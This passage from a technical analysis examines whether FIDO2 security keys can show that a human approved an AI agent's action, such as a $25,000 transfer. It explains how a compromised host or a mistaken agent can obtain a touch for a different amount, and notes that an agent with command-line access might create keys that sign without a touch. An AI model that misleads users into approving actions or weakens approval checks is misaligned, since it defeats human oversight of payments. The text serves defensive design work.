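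Lundberg gives an important reason to keep the signing key separate from the login key. A login signature covers 69 bytes in a known layout. If a website could ask the login key to sign any bytes it liked, it could compose those 69 bytes itself, with another site's identifier and the touch flag set, and get a valid login signature for that site.

Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* divides the process into four steps:

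1. *Generate the key.* The user touches the device once, and it creates a credential with a signing key. The service saves the credential's identifier, a handle for the signing key, and a *public seed*.
2. *Derive a public key.* The service's server uses the seed to produce a new public key and a *ticket* that goes with it. It can repeat this as often as it likes without the device.
3. *Sign.* The client sends the device the bytes to sign, normally a hash, with the handle and the ticket. After a touch, the device works out the matching private key, signs, and discards that private key.
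4. *Verify.* Anyone with the derived public key can check the signature with a standard ECDSA library.

For the $25,000 transfer, the bytes in step 3 would be the hash of the same record, which would still need its nonce and expiry. The seven checks would change slightly, because the server would look for the hash in the signed bytes instead of in the challenge.

Yubico warns developers, "Do not use this in production", because the extension and its algorithm will change before general release. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) reports that no stable browser supported the extension as of September, and that developers could reach it only through Yubico's software kits. The draft was then at version 4, from August 2025, and a fifth was in preparation. A browser may ignore an extension it doesn't support, so enrolment can succeed without the device creating a signing key. The service has to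 check the reply for the key.

### What the raw signature covers

The raw signature covers only the supplied bytes and contains no origin, service identifier or flags. In the discussion of the proposal, Lundberg, posting as emlun (2024), explains that the extension inherits WebAuthn's origin binding, which limits the websites that can request a signature with a given key. But somebody who later receives only the record, the signature and the public key can't tell which site made the request.

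The service also has only indirect evidence that someone touched the device. When the device creates a signing key, it fixes whether the key requires user presence or verification, and the attestation covers that setting. A service that keeps the attestation can infer that this model of device signs with that key only after a touch. It has to check the setting at enrolment, because Lundberg's proposal also allows keys that sign unattended. In version 3 of the draft, a browser always requests a key that requires a touch, but a program that communicates directly with the device can request one that doesn't. An agent with command-line access might be able to run such a program.

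A service can recover the missing information if it keeps the device's whole reply. The device returns the raw signature inside the authenticator data, as Yubico's *Class PreviewSignExtension* documents. The parent credential then signs that data together with the hash of the client data, as in any assertion. This outer signature covers the origin, the flags and the raw signature. If the bank discards the outer assertion, it loses the direct evidence of a touch.

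| | Assertion with the action's hash as challenge | Raw signature from the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bytes | Authenticator data and the hash of the client data | The supplied bytes, normally the record's hash |
| Origin | In the client data | Only in the accompanying assertion |
| Touch and PIN | Flags in every signature | Policy set at creation; flags only in the accompanying assertion |
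| Needed for checking | Record, client data, authenticator data and public key | Record and derived public key |
| Software for checking | Must understand WebAuthn | Any standard ECDSA library |
| Availability | Existing browsers and keys | Preview on YubiKey 5.8, through Yubico's software kits |

The standard assertion is better for the bank's own records because it contains more evidence and works now. The raw signature is more useful when the approval has to go to somebody else, such as a supplier who wants a signed PDF. The extension may eventually make such approvals easier to share, but a service can already attribute an agent's payments without it.

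### Derived keys and attribution

The preview creates its signing keys with an algorithm called Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG). Lundberg and Bradley (2026), in *The Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG) algorithm*, describe a way for one party to create public keys for another without learning the private keys. In the bank's case, the calculation runs roughly as follows, with *G* for a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and *N* for the order of that point:

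```
In the security key, once:
  private seed = (b, m)     public seed = (B, M)     B = b·G

On the bank's server, for each new public key:
  (k, ticket) = Encapsulate(M, random bytes)
  t           = PRF(k)
  public key    P = B + t·G

In the security key, for each signature:
  k           = Decapsulate(m, ticket)
  t           = PRF(k)
  private key   p = b + t  mod N
```

*Encapsulate* produces a secret *k* and a ticket from which only the holder of *m* can recover *k*. PRF is a function whose output looks random. The private key *p* matches the public key *P* because p·G = b·G + t·G = B + t·G = P. The bank knows *t* but not *b*, so it can't work out *p*.

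Two derived public keys look unrelated to an outsider. This suits a digital identity wallet, whose owner doesn't want two shops to discover that they share a customer. It seems to be the wrong property for attribution, because the bank wants to trace every approval to the bookkeeper.

The bank itself can make the link because it derived the keys. Lundberg and Bradley note that an issuer that derives keys this way is assured that all the private keys belong to the same secure hardware. Yubico's storage instructions list the credential's identifier, the key handle and the public seed, along with each derivation's public key, ticket and context label. If the bank files all of this under the bookkeeper's name, it can look up any derived key.

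It is harder to convince someone outside the bank that *P* came from the bookkeeper's seed. Yubico tells developers they need not store the random bytes from each derivation, because the ticket contains what the device needs. But an outsider can't confirm where *P* came from using the ticket alone. A dishonest employee could create an ordinary key pair, sign a payment with it, and file the public key under the bookkeeper's name. Her security key could expose the fraud, but she might have lost it by then.

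The bank can avoid this by keeping the random bytes and the context string from the derivation. ARKG is deterministic when the caller supplies the randomness, so an investigator with those values and the attested public seed can repeat the derivation and should get the same public key and ticket. Some implementations generate the random bytes internally and would not give them to the bank. Anyone with the saved values can link the key to the bookkeeper's device, so the bank should disclose them only when a dispute requires it.

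A simpler arrangement is to derive one public key at enrolment and use it for all her approvals at that bank. The test signature at enrolment could then use this key. Her approvals would be linkable to each other, but unlinkability has no obvious value when one bank already holds all of them under her name.

### The claim that a touch proves conscious approval

A Tech Times article that the FIDO Alliance carried on its website claims that, with the new firmware, touching a YubiKey to approve an agent's database change proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now". Yubico's launch announcement is somewhat more careful, promising "verifiable, hardware-backed authorization", though the company's product chief also speaks of "dynamic verification of human intent".

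A security key's signature can approve one specific action, but this depends mainly on the server rather than the key's firmware. The server has to write a complete record of the action, send the record's hash as the challenge, and run only what the record describes. An older key can sign that hash too. If the server sends a random challenge instead, a touch on a YubiKey with 5.8 firmware doesn't approve any particular database change.

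The evidence also doesn't fully support "right now", because neither kind of signature contains a time from the device. A fresh nonce limits how old a signature can be, as a random challenge does for a login, but a raw signature over a document without a nonce has no such limit.

Signing the record's hash doesn't make the presence flag stronger evidence of conscious approval, because the person may never have read the record. Suppose the agent has two transfers pending, one for $250 and one for $25,000, and the bookkeeper thinks she is approving the smaller one. If the host sends her key the challenge for the larger one, her touch produces a valid signature for the $25,000 transfer.

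## What a compromised computer does to the proof

The bookkeeper could sign for the wrong amount even with only one transfer pending, because the host can describe that transfer falsely. Suppose the agent submits the $25,000 transfer, and hostile software on her computer makes the screen read $25:

1. The bank writes a record for $25,000, hashes it and sends the hash as the challenge.
2. The host displays "$25.00 to Northgate Supplies" and asks her to approve it.
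3. The host sends her key the bank's service identifier and the hash of the client data, which contains the bank's challenge unaltered.
4. She reads the screen, agrees to pay $25, enters her PIN and touches the key.
5. The key signs its 69 bytes, and the host returns the assertion.
6. The assertion passes the bank's seven checks, since the record, the challenge and the pending payment are all for $25,000. The bank pays.

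The host did not have to alter a single signed byte. Compare this with an honest approval of the same transfer:

```
                     honest host         dishonest host
amount on screen     $25,000.00          $25.00
amount in record     $25,000.00          $25,000.00
challenge            SHA-256(record)     SHA-256(record)
flags                0x05                0x05
seven checks         pass                pass
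amount paid          $25,000.00          $25,000.00
```

Only the first line differs, and neither the key nor the bank receives it. The bank could ask the host for a screenshot, but software that falsifies the screen can also falsify the screenshot.

The assertion therefore proves that the bookkeeper's key signed the record for $25,000, but not that she agreed to pay $25,000. If she says her screen showed $25, the assertion neither supports nor contradicts her, and someone who had knowingly approved the payment could say the same.

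This can also happen without malware. An agent that has misread an invoice might ask her in its chat window to touch her security key for a $25 courier fee. If she touches it without reading the bank's page, she will approve $25,000, even though the computer's browser and operating system are working correctly.

### Smart cards and untrusted terminals

*Authentication and Delegation with Smart-Cards* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) addressed this problem long before FIDO2. People need a machine to do the cryptography that proves who they are or delegates their authority to a computer. In most systems of the time, they had to trust whichever computer they were using. The paper proposed a smart card with enough computing power to do the cryptography itself.

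Balfanz and Felten pointed out in *Hand-Held Computers Can Be Better Smart Cards* (1999) that smart cards protect private keys from malicious applications, but that such an application could still make the card sign "any message, at any time" without its owner knowing. They suggested using small hand-held computers instead, because these can communicate with the user directly.

A FIDO2 key partly addresses this objection, because it waits for a touch before signing and the data it signs identifies one service. But an agent logged in to the bank can create a new challenge for the key to sign by submitting a new transfer.

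*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) works out exactly when a person can communicate securely with a server through a dishonest computer. The model has a human, a trusted device, the dishonest computer and the server. The human can read, compare and pass on messages and make up random values, but can't do cryptography and has no direct link to the server. An adversary controls everything that passes through the computer, but links that avoid it are secure.

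If the human starts with no secret knowledge, a secure channel to the server is possible only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The device can send messages to the human, and the human has some path to the server, which may run through the dishonest computer.
- The human can enter messages into the device, and the device has some path to the server, which may also run through the computer.

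If neither holds, no protocol can provide the channel, however ingenious it is.

A security key without a screen seems to meet the second condition, since the bookkeeper touches it and its signature reaches the bank. But in the model the human can enter a real message, such as an amount, while a touch is the same for $25 as for $25,000. The bank can learn at most that someone approved a request, and the computer controls which request that was. Basin and colleagues do not discuss touch buttons, but their result seems to apply, because the link from the human to the device can't carry the information the bank needs.

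A printed sheet can protect against a compromised computer better than a security key can. One of the paper's examples is *code voting*, in which the election authority sends each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate's name. The voter types one code into the computer. The computer can't change the vote to another candidate because it doesn't have the other codes. This works because the authority can list the candidates in advance, whereas a bank can't print a code for every possible payee and amount.

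For messages that nobody has listed in advance, Basin and colleagues describe a device with a small display. The user types a message into the computer, which forwards it to the device. The device displays the message and a short code, which it computes from the message and a secret it shares with the server. The user checks the message and types the code into the computer, which sends both to the server. The computer can read the message, but it can't substitute another without the user or the server finding out. Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, confirmed this. The channel is authentic but not confidential, which is enough for attribution.

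### What the FIDO2 proofs assume

Cryptographers have proved a good deal about FIDO2, but none of it rules out the $25,000 transfer. *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2021) gave the first cryptographic proofs covering both WebAuthn and CTAP. It analysed the two protocols separately and then in combination.

For WebAuthn, they proved that if a server accepts a login, exactly one session on the enrolled authenticator matches it, and that session goes back to one registration. They assumed a sound hash function and signature scheme, a tamper-proof authenticator, and an attestation key unique to each device, which ordinary batch attestation doesn't provide. The WebAuthn proof holds even if the client (the browser or other program that passes messages between the server and the key) is untrusted.

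The theorem holds for the $25,000 transfer because the bank's session matches a session in the bookkeeper's key, and both have the same challenge. It does not require the bookkeeper's understanding of the transfer to match either session.

CTAP, by contrast, is meant to ensure that a program can use the key only if the user has given that program the PIN. Barbosa and colleagues defined four levels of security for this and found that CTAP 2.0 reached only the weakest. Each time the key powered up, it generated one access token and gave that token to every program that supplied the PIN. If an attacker corrupted one of those programs, the others lost their protection too.

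The combined guarantee assumes an honest client, and in particular that the browser window where the user types the PIN is isolated from malicious code. In the paper's analysis, if the client is honest and only one program has gained access to the key since it powered up, a plain touch is enough to confirm the intended server. If several programs have gained access, the user can't tell which program's request the touch will approve, unless the key or the client can identify it. Barbosa and colleagues later corrected their proofs and revised the combined model, most recently in May 2022.

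In 2023, Bindel, Cremers and Zhao, in *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*, extended the analysis to newer versions and to keys enrolled without attestation. They showed that the server and the key also agree on the user presence and user verification settings. For an attacker who does not interfere with registration, they bounded the chance of breaking WebAuthn's authentication:

```
chance ≤ C(r,2)·2⁻¹²⁸ + C(c,2)·2⁻¹²⁸ + ε_hash + 2r·ε_sig
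```

*r* is the number of registrations, *c* is the number of login challenges, and C(n,2) is the number of pairs among *n* items. The last two terms cover the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash and the chance of forging a signature. With a billion challenges, the second term is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹.

The formula has no term for the chance that someone touches the key under a false impression. Bindel and colleagues leave users implicit in the model and assume that they always supply the touch or verification when the protocol requires it. This is a sensible way to analyse a protocol, but it doesn't distinguish an informed touch from one obtained by deception. A court told that FIDO2 is "provably secure" should also be told about this assumption.

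The 2023 paper also claimed that CTAP 2.1 limits the damage from a corrupted program better than CTAP 2.0, because the key replaces its access token after every use. *Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the security claim as stated. The earlier model let an attacker control the last message that the key sends to the client during access setup, and CTAP 2.1 isn't secure against that. The 2025 paper instead proves security in a slightly weaker model.

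They also proposed that the key authenticate its replies to the client. At present, a malicious USB device or a small piece of malware can replace a reply on its way to an honest browser, which could register an attacker's public key at enrolment. The change would let the browser detect the replacement. It would not help with the $25 screen if the browser were dishonest, because the stronger guarantee also applies only to honest clients.

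*A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) notes in its review of earlier work that FIDO2 "was shown not to be provably secure against malware".

### A test of whether people notice

The proofs leave out the user, so only experiments can show whether people notice a false prompt. *Breaching Security Keys without Root* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2024) reports an experiment with 20 university students, nearly all of whom already knew two-factor authentication. The students used YubiKey and Google Titan keys to log in to a test site on a Windows 10 laptop.

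Before a key blinks, Windows displays a message naming the service and the browser requesting to use the key. The researchers explained this message to the participants, told them to check the names, and asked them not to approve anything suspicious. After ten practice logins, each participant made 30 more. In nine of these, chosen at random, a false message covered the real one and named the service the participant expected.

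| Type of request | Requests | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 420 | 411 | 97.9% |
| Deceptive | 180 | 172 | 95.6% |

The participants were almost as likely to approve a deceptive request as a genuine one. They refused eight deceptive requests and nine genuine ones, too few refusals to show that they could tell the difference. Afterwards, 70% said they had noticed nothing suspicious.

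It would be unfair to blame most of this on carelessness, because the false message covered the real service name. Even a participant who followed the instructions perfectly would have read the expected name. More training probably wouldn't have helped much, since the participants had been trained minutes earlier.

The 95.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often a bookkeeper would approve a false payment. The sample was small, the accounts were dummies, and thirty logins at five-second intervals encourage people to touch the key automatically. Someone about to send money might be more careful. On the other hand, the Windows message names the service and the browser but not the amount. If the host substitutes one payment for another at the same bank, the message is still accurate, so the attacker doesn't need to cover it.

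Mahdad and colleagues report that their attack also got past nearly all the two-factor login methods that Outlook, Facebook, Google and Twitter used. Their program didn't need administrator rights. Of the eight antivirus products they tested, only AVG gave a warning, and it then let the program run. A clean antivirus scan of the bookkeeper's computer would therefore be weak evidence that her screen had been accurate.

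The researchers propose two defences. Manufacturers could add a small, cheap display to the key that shows the service and the browser, and operating systems could limit what other programs may draw over a security message, although blocking all such drawing would interfere with legitimate software. They acknowledge that these defences may stop an attacker from substituting a different service, but not a different request to the same service. For example, the display would show "bank.example" whether the payment was $25 or $25,000.

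The 2026 standards, WebAuthn Level 3 and CTAP 2.3, still depend on the host because neither adds a signed field for what the screen showed. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, also from 2026, reports a working attack that deceives users.

Agents have changed the situation more than the standards have. The attack in the 2024 study required getting a malicious program onto the victim's machine, but an attacker may now only need to mislead the agent that the bookkeeper already runs.

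### What survives at each depth

How much the bank can still prove depends on which part of the system the hostile software controls. The table covers the case where the bank hashes a complete record into the challenge and makes all seven checks, and the key has no screen. "Unknown" means that the assertion is no longer evidence for the statement, which may still be true.

| Compromised layer | This key signed this exact record | Someone touched the key | Someone entered the PIN for this approval | The signed origin is true | The screen showed the real action |
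|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script in the bank's own page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown; the system's message still names the right service, but no amount |
| Browser extension that can edit pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Unknown, on every site the extension can edit |
| Browser | Yes | Yes | Only if the operating system collected the PIN | Unknown, because the browser writes the origin | Unknown |
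| Operating system | Yes | Yes | Unknown, because the host can resend a PIN it has seen | Unknown | Unknown |
| Authenticator | Unknown; someone else may hold the private key | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The property in the last column fails first, because a script in the page can make the bookkeeper sign something different from what she reads. The properties in the first two columns hold until the authenticator itself is compromised.

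An ordinary program running under the user's account gives an attacker more control than a compromised browser but less than a compromised operating system. The program in the 2024 study was of this type, and it could still hide the operating system's own message. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that such messages are reliable just because nobody had administrator access.

The PIN column applies differently to keys with a fingerprint reader, because the fingerprint goes straight to the key and the host never handles it. But many of these keys also accept a PIN, and the user verification flag doesn't record which method was used. If the host has ever seen the PIN, the flag may not show that anyone used the reader.

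For the bottom row, *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* gives the example of a corrupted authenticator that generates keys the attacker already knows. The attacker could then send the bank valid signatures with any flags they chose, unless attestation had exposed the device at enrolment.

The table covers only signatures, but a security key also accepts other commands. According to *CTRAPS* (2024), existing formal analyses did not cover attacks in which software impersonates a legitimate client or exploits confusion between commands. During such an attack, someone who touches a key to log in may be approving something other than a login.

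In a dispute, the bank will rarely know which row applies. If the agent had command-line access, or nobody can establish how tightly its operator confined it, the bank should claim only what the operating-system row supports, which is that this key signed this record and registered a touch.

### What the key still prevents

Even an attacker who controls the operating system can't read the private key out of a sound security key. Extracting it requires physical access and a hardware flaw such as EUCLEAK. If the agent had used an SSH key stored in a file, hostile software could copy the file and keep signing from another computer for months. With a security key, the attacker can get new signatures only while the key is connected to a computer the attacker controls.

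In *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange*, Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed protocols for similar containment. With these protocols, a login from a fully compromised computer doesn't endanger the user's past or future sessions from uncompromised ones. Likewise, if the bookkeeper moves her security key to a clean computer, the attacker can't reach her approvals there. She should change her PIN first, and the bank should end any open sessions, because a stolen session token still works without the key.

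The host also can't make the key report a touch that the key did not register, so the bank's check of the presence flag still works. Each touch approves one challenge and therefore one record. An attacker who wants forty transfers needs forty touches, unless the bank allows one record to cover a batch.

The touch requirement forces the attacker to wait until someone is ready to touch the key. The bookkeeper can refuse a request she wasn't expecting by not touching the key. That doesn't help with the $25 payment, because she is expecting the key to blink.

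A redirected touch can still leave traces. If her touch approved the $25,000 transfer, the $25 payment she thought she was making has no signature. Either that payment never goes through, or the host has to ask her for another touch, perhaps by claiming that the first attempt failed. The bank can look for two approvals in quick succession, or for a small transfer that expired unsigned shortly before or after a large one. Neither is conclusive, since real requests also time out and people retry them. She has a better chance of discovering the large transfer herself if she checks her account on a device the agent can't reach.

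If the key was working properly and nobody had tampered with its sensor, the bookkeeper can't plausibly claim that the agent made the $25,000 transfer without anyone touching her key. She can still claim that someone else touched it, or that she touched it to approve a $25 payment. To answer the second claim, the bank needs evidence of what she saw, which the assertion doesn't contain.

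## Showing the person the true action

The bank can't reconstruct afterwards what the bookkeeper's screen showed her, so it has to arrange in advance for her to read each transfer on a *trusted display*, a screen whose content the host can't alter or imitate. The device with that screen must also sign what it showed.

The same device needs to show the action and sign it. Suppose the bank sends pending transfers to a small display on her desk, while her screenless key stays plugged into the laptop. The agent submits one transfer for $25 and another for $25,000. She reads the $25 transfer on the display and touches her key to approve it, but the laptop has sent the key the challenge for the $25,000 transfer. Both devices worked correctly, but nothing tied the key's signature to the text on the display. A device that does both can hash the text on its own screen and sign the hash, which the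 bank can compare with its record.

According to Lindemann and Leddy's *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), a bank would have to show an auditor that the signing key was under the user's full control and that the user "actually had the ability to see the transaction text". Enrolment records can help establish who controlled the key. Whether the user could see the text depends on what displayed it and whether other software could cover it. "Ability" is the right word, because no device can prove that the user read the text.

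*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a FIDO2 security key without a screen does not meet this kind of requirement on its own.

With a trusted display, a button is enough to approve an action. If the device shows $25,000 and will sign nothing else, pressing the button approves that amount, and the person doesn't have to type it.

### Transaction confirmation in WebAuthn

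The FIDO protocols already have a feature for this, called *transaction confirmation*. It comes from UAF, an older FIDO protocol for phone apps, where Lindemann and Leddy describe it as follows:

1. The service sends a challenge together with the transaction, as text or an image.
2. The authenticator, or privileged software that works with it, displays the transaction and the name of the app or site that requested it.
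3. If the user confirms, the authenticator signs a response that includes a hash of the transaction.
4. The service checks the response against the transaction it sent.

WebAuthn Level 1 had optional extensions for the same purpose, including txAuthSimple for displaying a short text. According to Noor, whose company StrongKey makes FIDO server software, W3C policy allowed them in Level 1 because extensions aren't mandatory. No browser had implemented them by Level 2, so the same policy required their removal. Lundberg (2021) adds that representatives of the major browsers had said they had no plans to implement them. Support from key manufacturers would not have been enough, because the request reaches the key through the browser.

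By March 2024 the working group was discussing a new version. The design, as timcappalli (2025), in *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, records it, put the text in different places depending on what had displayed it:

```
The browser showed the text:
  client data        = type, challenge, origin, text
  authenticator data = as for a login

The authenticator showed the text:
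  authenticator data = service identifier hash, flags, counter, text
```

The signature covers the text whether it is in the client data or the authenticator data. But the browser writes the client data, so text there is only as reliable as the browser. The authenticator writes the authenticator data, and the bank can use attestation to check that the authenticator is a model with a screen.

Dvořák (2024), who runs Wultra, a maker of such devices, supported the proposal. He argued that FIDO2 would have difficulty meeting banking rules without a way to send transaction data to an authenticator for display.

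The browser makers objected mainly to "untrusted text in a trusted UI", as Cappalli (2025) put it when reporting on a working group call in March 2025. People can rely on a browser's passkey prompt partly because websites can't write in it. If they could, a fraudulent shop could add "Touch your key to cancel this payment". ve7jtb, also in *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, adds that users would have to understand that WebAuthn now did two things, logging them in and signing on their behalf. ve7jtb thinks this is possible, but only with a lot of design work.

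The German Banking Industry Committee's *FIDO2* (2025), published six days before the call on behalf of associations representing about 1,700 banks, points out that CTAP gives a hardware token only a hash of the transaction data, and that a PC can't guarantee a secure environment for displaying the data itself. The committee concluded that banks could not use FIDO2 as it stood for secure authentication in online banking. It asked for a standard way to send the full transaction to a token with a screen, and for the token to include a hash of the displayed data in its reply. When Cappalli announced the plan to close the proposal, M.A. (2025) replied that this would hinder the use of passkeys for signing transactions, and asked whether the concern applied even to plain text.

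The two sides were partly arguing about different screens. The objection is a good one for text shown in the browser's own prompt, but if the token has a screen, the browser only needs to pass the text along. A dishonest site could still send misleading text to the token, but the signature it received would cover that misleading text and would be of little use as evidence that the user had agreed to something else.

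The proposal was closed on 2 April 2025. An alternative replaced the single free text with structured fields, so the browser and authenticator could distinguish moving money from, say, sharing health data with a hospital. Miller (2025), in *Structured confirmation extension*, closed this alternative in June. Structured fields would have answered much of the objection to free text, so that objection probably wasn't the only obstacle.

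In October 2025, the FIDO2 working group asked to reopen the discussion. Lindemann (2025), in *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)*, requested an official way to send a confirmation prompt to an authenticator, so that manufacturers would not have to misuse parts of the protocol meant for other purposes. The browser would show the prompt if the authenticator had no screen. Nadalin (2025) closed the request six weeks later with the comment "No browser vendor interest to implement".

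Level 4 doesn't yet look likely to change this. The working group's agenda for 24 June 2026 records agreement to use the Level 3 text as the first public draft of Level 4 (W3C, 2026). It still lists Lindemann's request, but without a milestone. The April list on the WebAuthn specification wiki had no confirmation feature. It did include raw signing, but a key that receives only a hash can't display the action, whichever extension signs the hash. A more modest item on the June agenda would let a site suggest wording other than "sign in" for the browser's prompt. The bookkeeper might then understand that she wasn't logging in, but the prompt still wouldn't show that she was paying $25,000.

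### Secure Payment Confirmation

Browser makers have accepted a narrower feature for payments, *Secure Payment Confirmation*. It is a separate programming interface built on WebAuthn, in which the browser itself shows the payment details in a dialog. ve7jtb explains that browser makers are comfortable with it because the dialog shows tightly limited information and presents it as a financial transaction.

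For the bookkeeper's transfer, it would work like this:

1. The bank's page gives the browser the payee's name, the amount, the paying account and a challenge.
2. The browser shows the payment in its own dialog, which the page can't edit.
3. She agrees and authenticates.
4. The browser writes the displayed details into the client data, and the authenticator signs over its hash.
5. The bank compares those details with its record before paying.

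The client data might look like this:

```
{"type":"payment.get","challenge":"(hash of the bank's record, as text)",
 "origin":"https://bank.example","crossOrigin":false,
 "payment":{"rpId":"bank.example","topOrigin":"https://bank.example",
   "payeeName":"Northgate Supplies",
   "total":{"value":"25000.00","currency":"USD"},
   "instrument":{"displayName":"Account ending 7733",
                 "icon":"(address of an image)"}}}
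```

This protects her against a hostile script in the bank's page. If the script passes $25 to the browser, the browser shows her that amount and writes it in the client data, and the bank rejects the assertion because its record is for $25,000. If the script passes $25,000, she sees the true amount. A compromised browser can defeat this by showing $25 and writing $25,000, and a program that can cover the browser's dialog can hide the true amount. The bank therefore still has to trust the browser and the operating system, but it no longer has to trust every script on its page.

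A payment confirmation has the type "payment.get" instead of "webauthn.get", so a server that checks the type can distinguish it from a login. Verbücheln (2025), in *Secure Payment Confirmation*, lists the possibility of misusing one as the other among the limits of ordinary WebAuthn.

The bank should still use the hash of its full record as the challenge, because the payment fields have no place for the payee's account number. The bookkeeper would also need to see that number to notice a substituted account, but the standard dialog has little room for it.

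W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is a Candidate Recommendation Draft from July, a stage short of a finished standard. The working group was still discussing versions for macOS and Windows in December 2025, according to W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025). July minutes by W3C (2026) show that the group had also not settled support for roaming authenticators, which include security keys, and had postponed the discussion for two weeks. A bank that has issued security keys therefore can't assume they will work with Secure Payment Confirmation.

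It is also useful only for payments. A developer can't use a payment dialog to approve an agent's deletion of a database, and a teacher can't use one to approve an agent's publication of a quiz.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google once offered *Protected Confirmation*, which could show any short text on a phone without relying on Android to display it accurately. It used the phone's trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the main processor that runs separately from the ordinary operating system.

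An app passed the text to the trusted execution environment (TEE), which took over the screen and displayed it. If the user confirmed, the TEE signed the message with a hash of what it had displayed. Because Android no longer controlled the screen, a malicious app could not draw over the prompt. Even malware that had taken over Android could not have displayed $25 and obtained a signature for $25,000. The user had to trust the phone's hardware and the small amount of software in the TEE.

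Lindemann and Leddy rated its security very highly in 2020, but noted that few devices supported it and that websites couldn't use it through WebAuthn. Google later deprecated it, and Breckenridge and colleagues give low adoption and high maintenance costs as the reasons. Unfortunately, too few phone makers and app developers adopted it, even though it met the requirement on a device people already carried.

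### Tokens with a screen and a keypad

A dedicated token can do the same job with its own screen. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed one example, the Wultra Talisman, which banks and companies issue to their customers. They found it had a trusted display, a button that software couldn't operate and an attested key that couldn't leave the device.

It is hard to get the transaction to the token because CTAP normally provides only the hash of the client data. One workaround, apparently the one ve7jtb warned Dvořák about, is to put a short transaction text in the credential identifier, making it unusually long. A service normally lists the credentials it will accept, and the browser passes their identifiers to the token, so a token designed for the purpose could extract the text.

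ve7jtb gives several reasons for caution. The method doesn't work with discoverable credentials, which a token can find without receiving a list. Long identifiers trigger bugs in iOS and macOS, and the method probably breaks the CTAP rules for certification. Chrome and other browsers have blocked similar attempts in the past.

Any such method also has to deal with a host that passes the token a text and a hash that don't belong together. The host could send the text for $25 beside the hash for $25,000, and the token couldn't detect the mismatch. It must therefore sign the text it displayed as well:

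```
token receives:  text, SHA-256(client data)
token displays:  text
token signs:     authenticator data, with SHA-256(text) added
                 || SHA-256(client data)

bank checks:     the token's SHA-256(text)
                 = SHA-256(text the bank wrote for this record)
```

If the host sends the text for $25, the bank finds the wrong hash and refuses to pay. If it sends the correct text, the bookkeeper sees $25,000 on the token. The token doesn't need to check whether the text came from the bank, because a signature over any other text won't match the bank's record.

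The bank must check that the assertion includes the hash of the text. A host might leave out the text and request an ordinary assertion, which the token could sign after a touch without displaying the amount. Such an assertion would pass all seven of the bank's usual checks. If a token model with a screen returns no displayed text, this may have happened, and the bank should treat the transfer as unapproved.

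When the bank looks up an attested model in the FIDO Metadata Service at enrolment, it can also check whether that model has a transaction display.

If the token has a keypad as well as a screen, the bookkeeper can enter her PIN on the token itself, so the host never receives it and can't resend it. She can also type in part of the transaction. Some banks already issue card readers that work this way. The customer inserts a bank card, enters the PIN and details such as the amount, and copies a code from the reader to the computer. Breckenridge and colleagues show that a keypad can carry a person's message reliably even if the display is not trusted, because the person enters the content instead of approving what is on the screen.

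They rate card readers as suitable only if the customer is honest, since the customer could let an agent use the card that holds the key. This is presumably possible because the card also works in a reader connected to a computer. The bank could therefore still have trouble attributing actions to a customer who handed over the card and PIN and later blamed the agent.

### Hardware wallets

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the keys to a person's cryptocurrency and signs transfers. Most have a screen, because their makers assumed the computer couldn't be trusted. On the Ledger devices that Breckenridge and colleagues examined, the agent can't run code on the device or draw on its screen. On the Flex and Stax, a protected chip reads the touchscreen directly. On the older Nano X, a second chip reads the two buttons, and the protected chip verifies the second chip's software at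 startup.

For attribution, an ordinary wallet key has the same drawback as a synced passkey, because anyone with its recovery phrase can usually make a copy. Breckenridge and colleagues avoid the problem in their prototype, Countersign, by using a separate *endorsement key* that the device generates and never exports. For the bookkeeper, the process would be:

1. At enrolment, the bank sends a challenge. The wallet signs it with the endorsement key, and the bank follows the key's certificate to Ledger's public root key.
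2. The bank also confirms that the signature came from the Countersign app, since Ledger's operating system binds each endorsement signature to the app that requested it.
3. When the agent submits a transfer, the wallet receives its text and displays it.
4. She presses both buttons on a Nano X, or holds the touchscreen on a Flex or Stax, and the wallet signs the displayed message.

If she loses the wallet, she must enrol a new one, because a recovery phrase would bring back the copying problem. She also has to trust Ledger's hardware, its operating system and the app. The app needs only about 150 lines of core code, but Ledger had not released such an app. The prototype doesn't use FIDO2, so the bank would have to add a separate signature check.

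### The Bybit theft

A separate screen helps only if the person using it can understand what it shows. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though its staff used hardware wallets and several people had to sign each transfer.

The attackers had compromised a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, whose web application Bybit used to prepare transactions for signing. They altered the application's JavaScript so that it behaved differently for Bybit:

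1. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer from a wallet that they normally kept offline.
2. The web page showed the signers the transfer they expected.
3. The altered script sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets. It would replace the code that controlled Bybit's wallet with code the attackers had written.
4. The hardware wallets did not present that transaction in a form the signers could readily understand, and they approved it.
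5. With enough signatures, the attackers replaced the code and emptied the wallet.

The hardware wallets signed the transaction they received, so the thieves didn't need to extract a private key or forge a signature. The signers had little choice but to rely on the web page to find out what the transaction did, which is known as *blind signing*. Requiring several signatures didn't help much, because all the signers used the same web application and saw the same false description.

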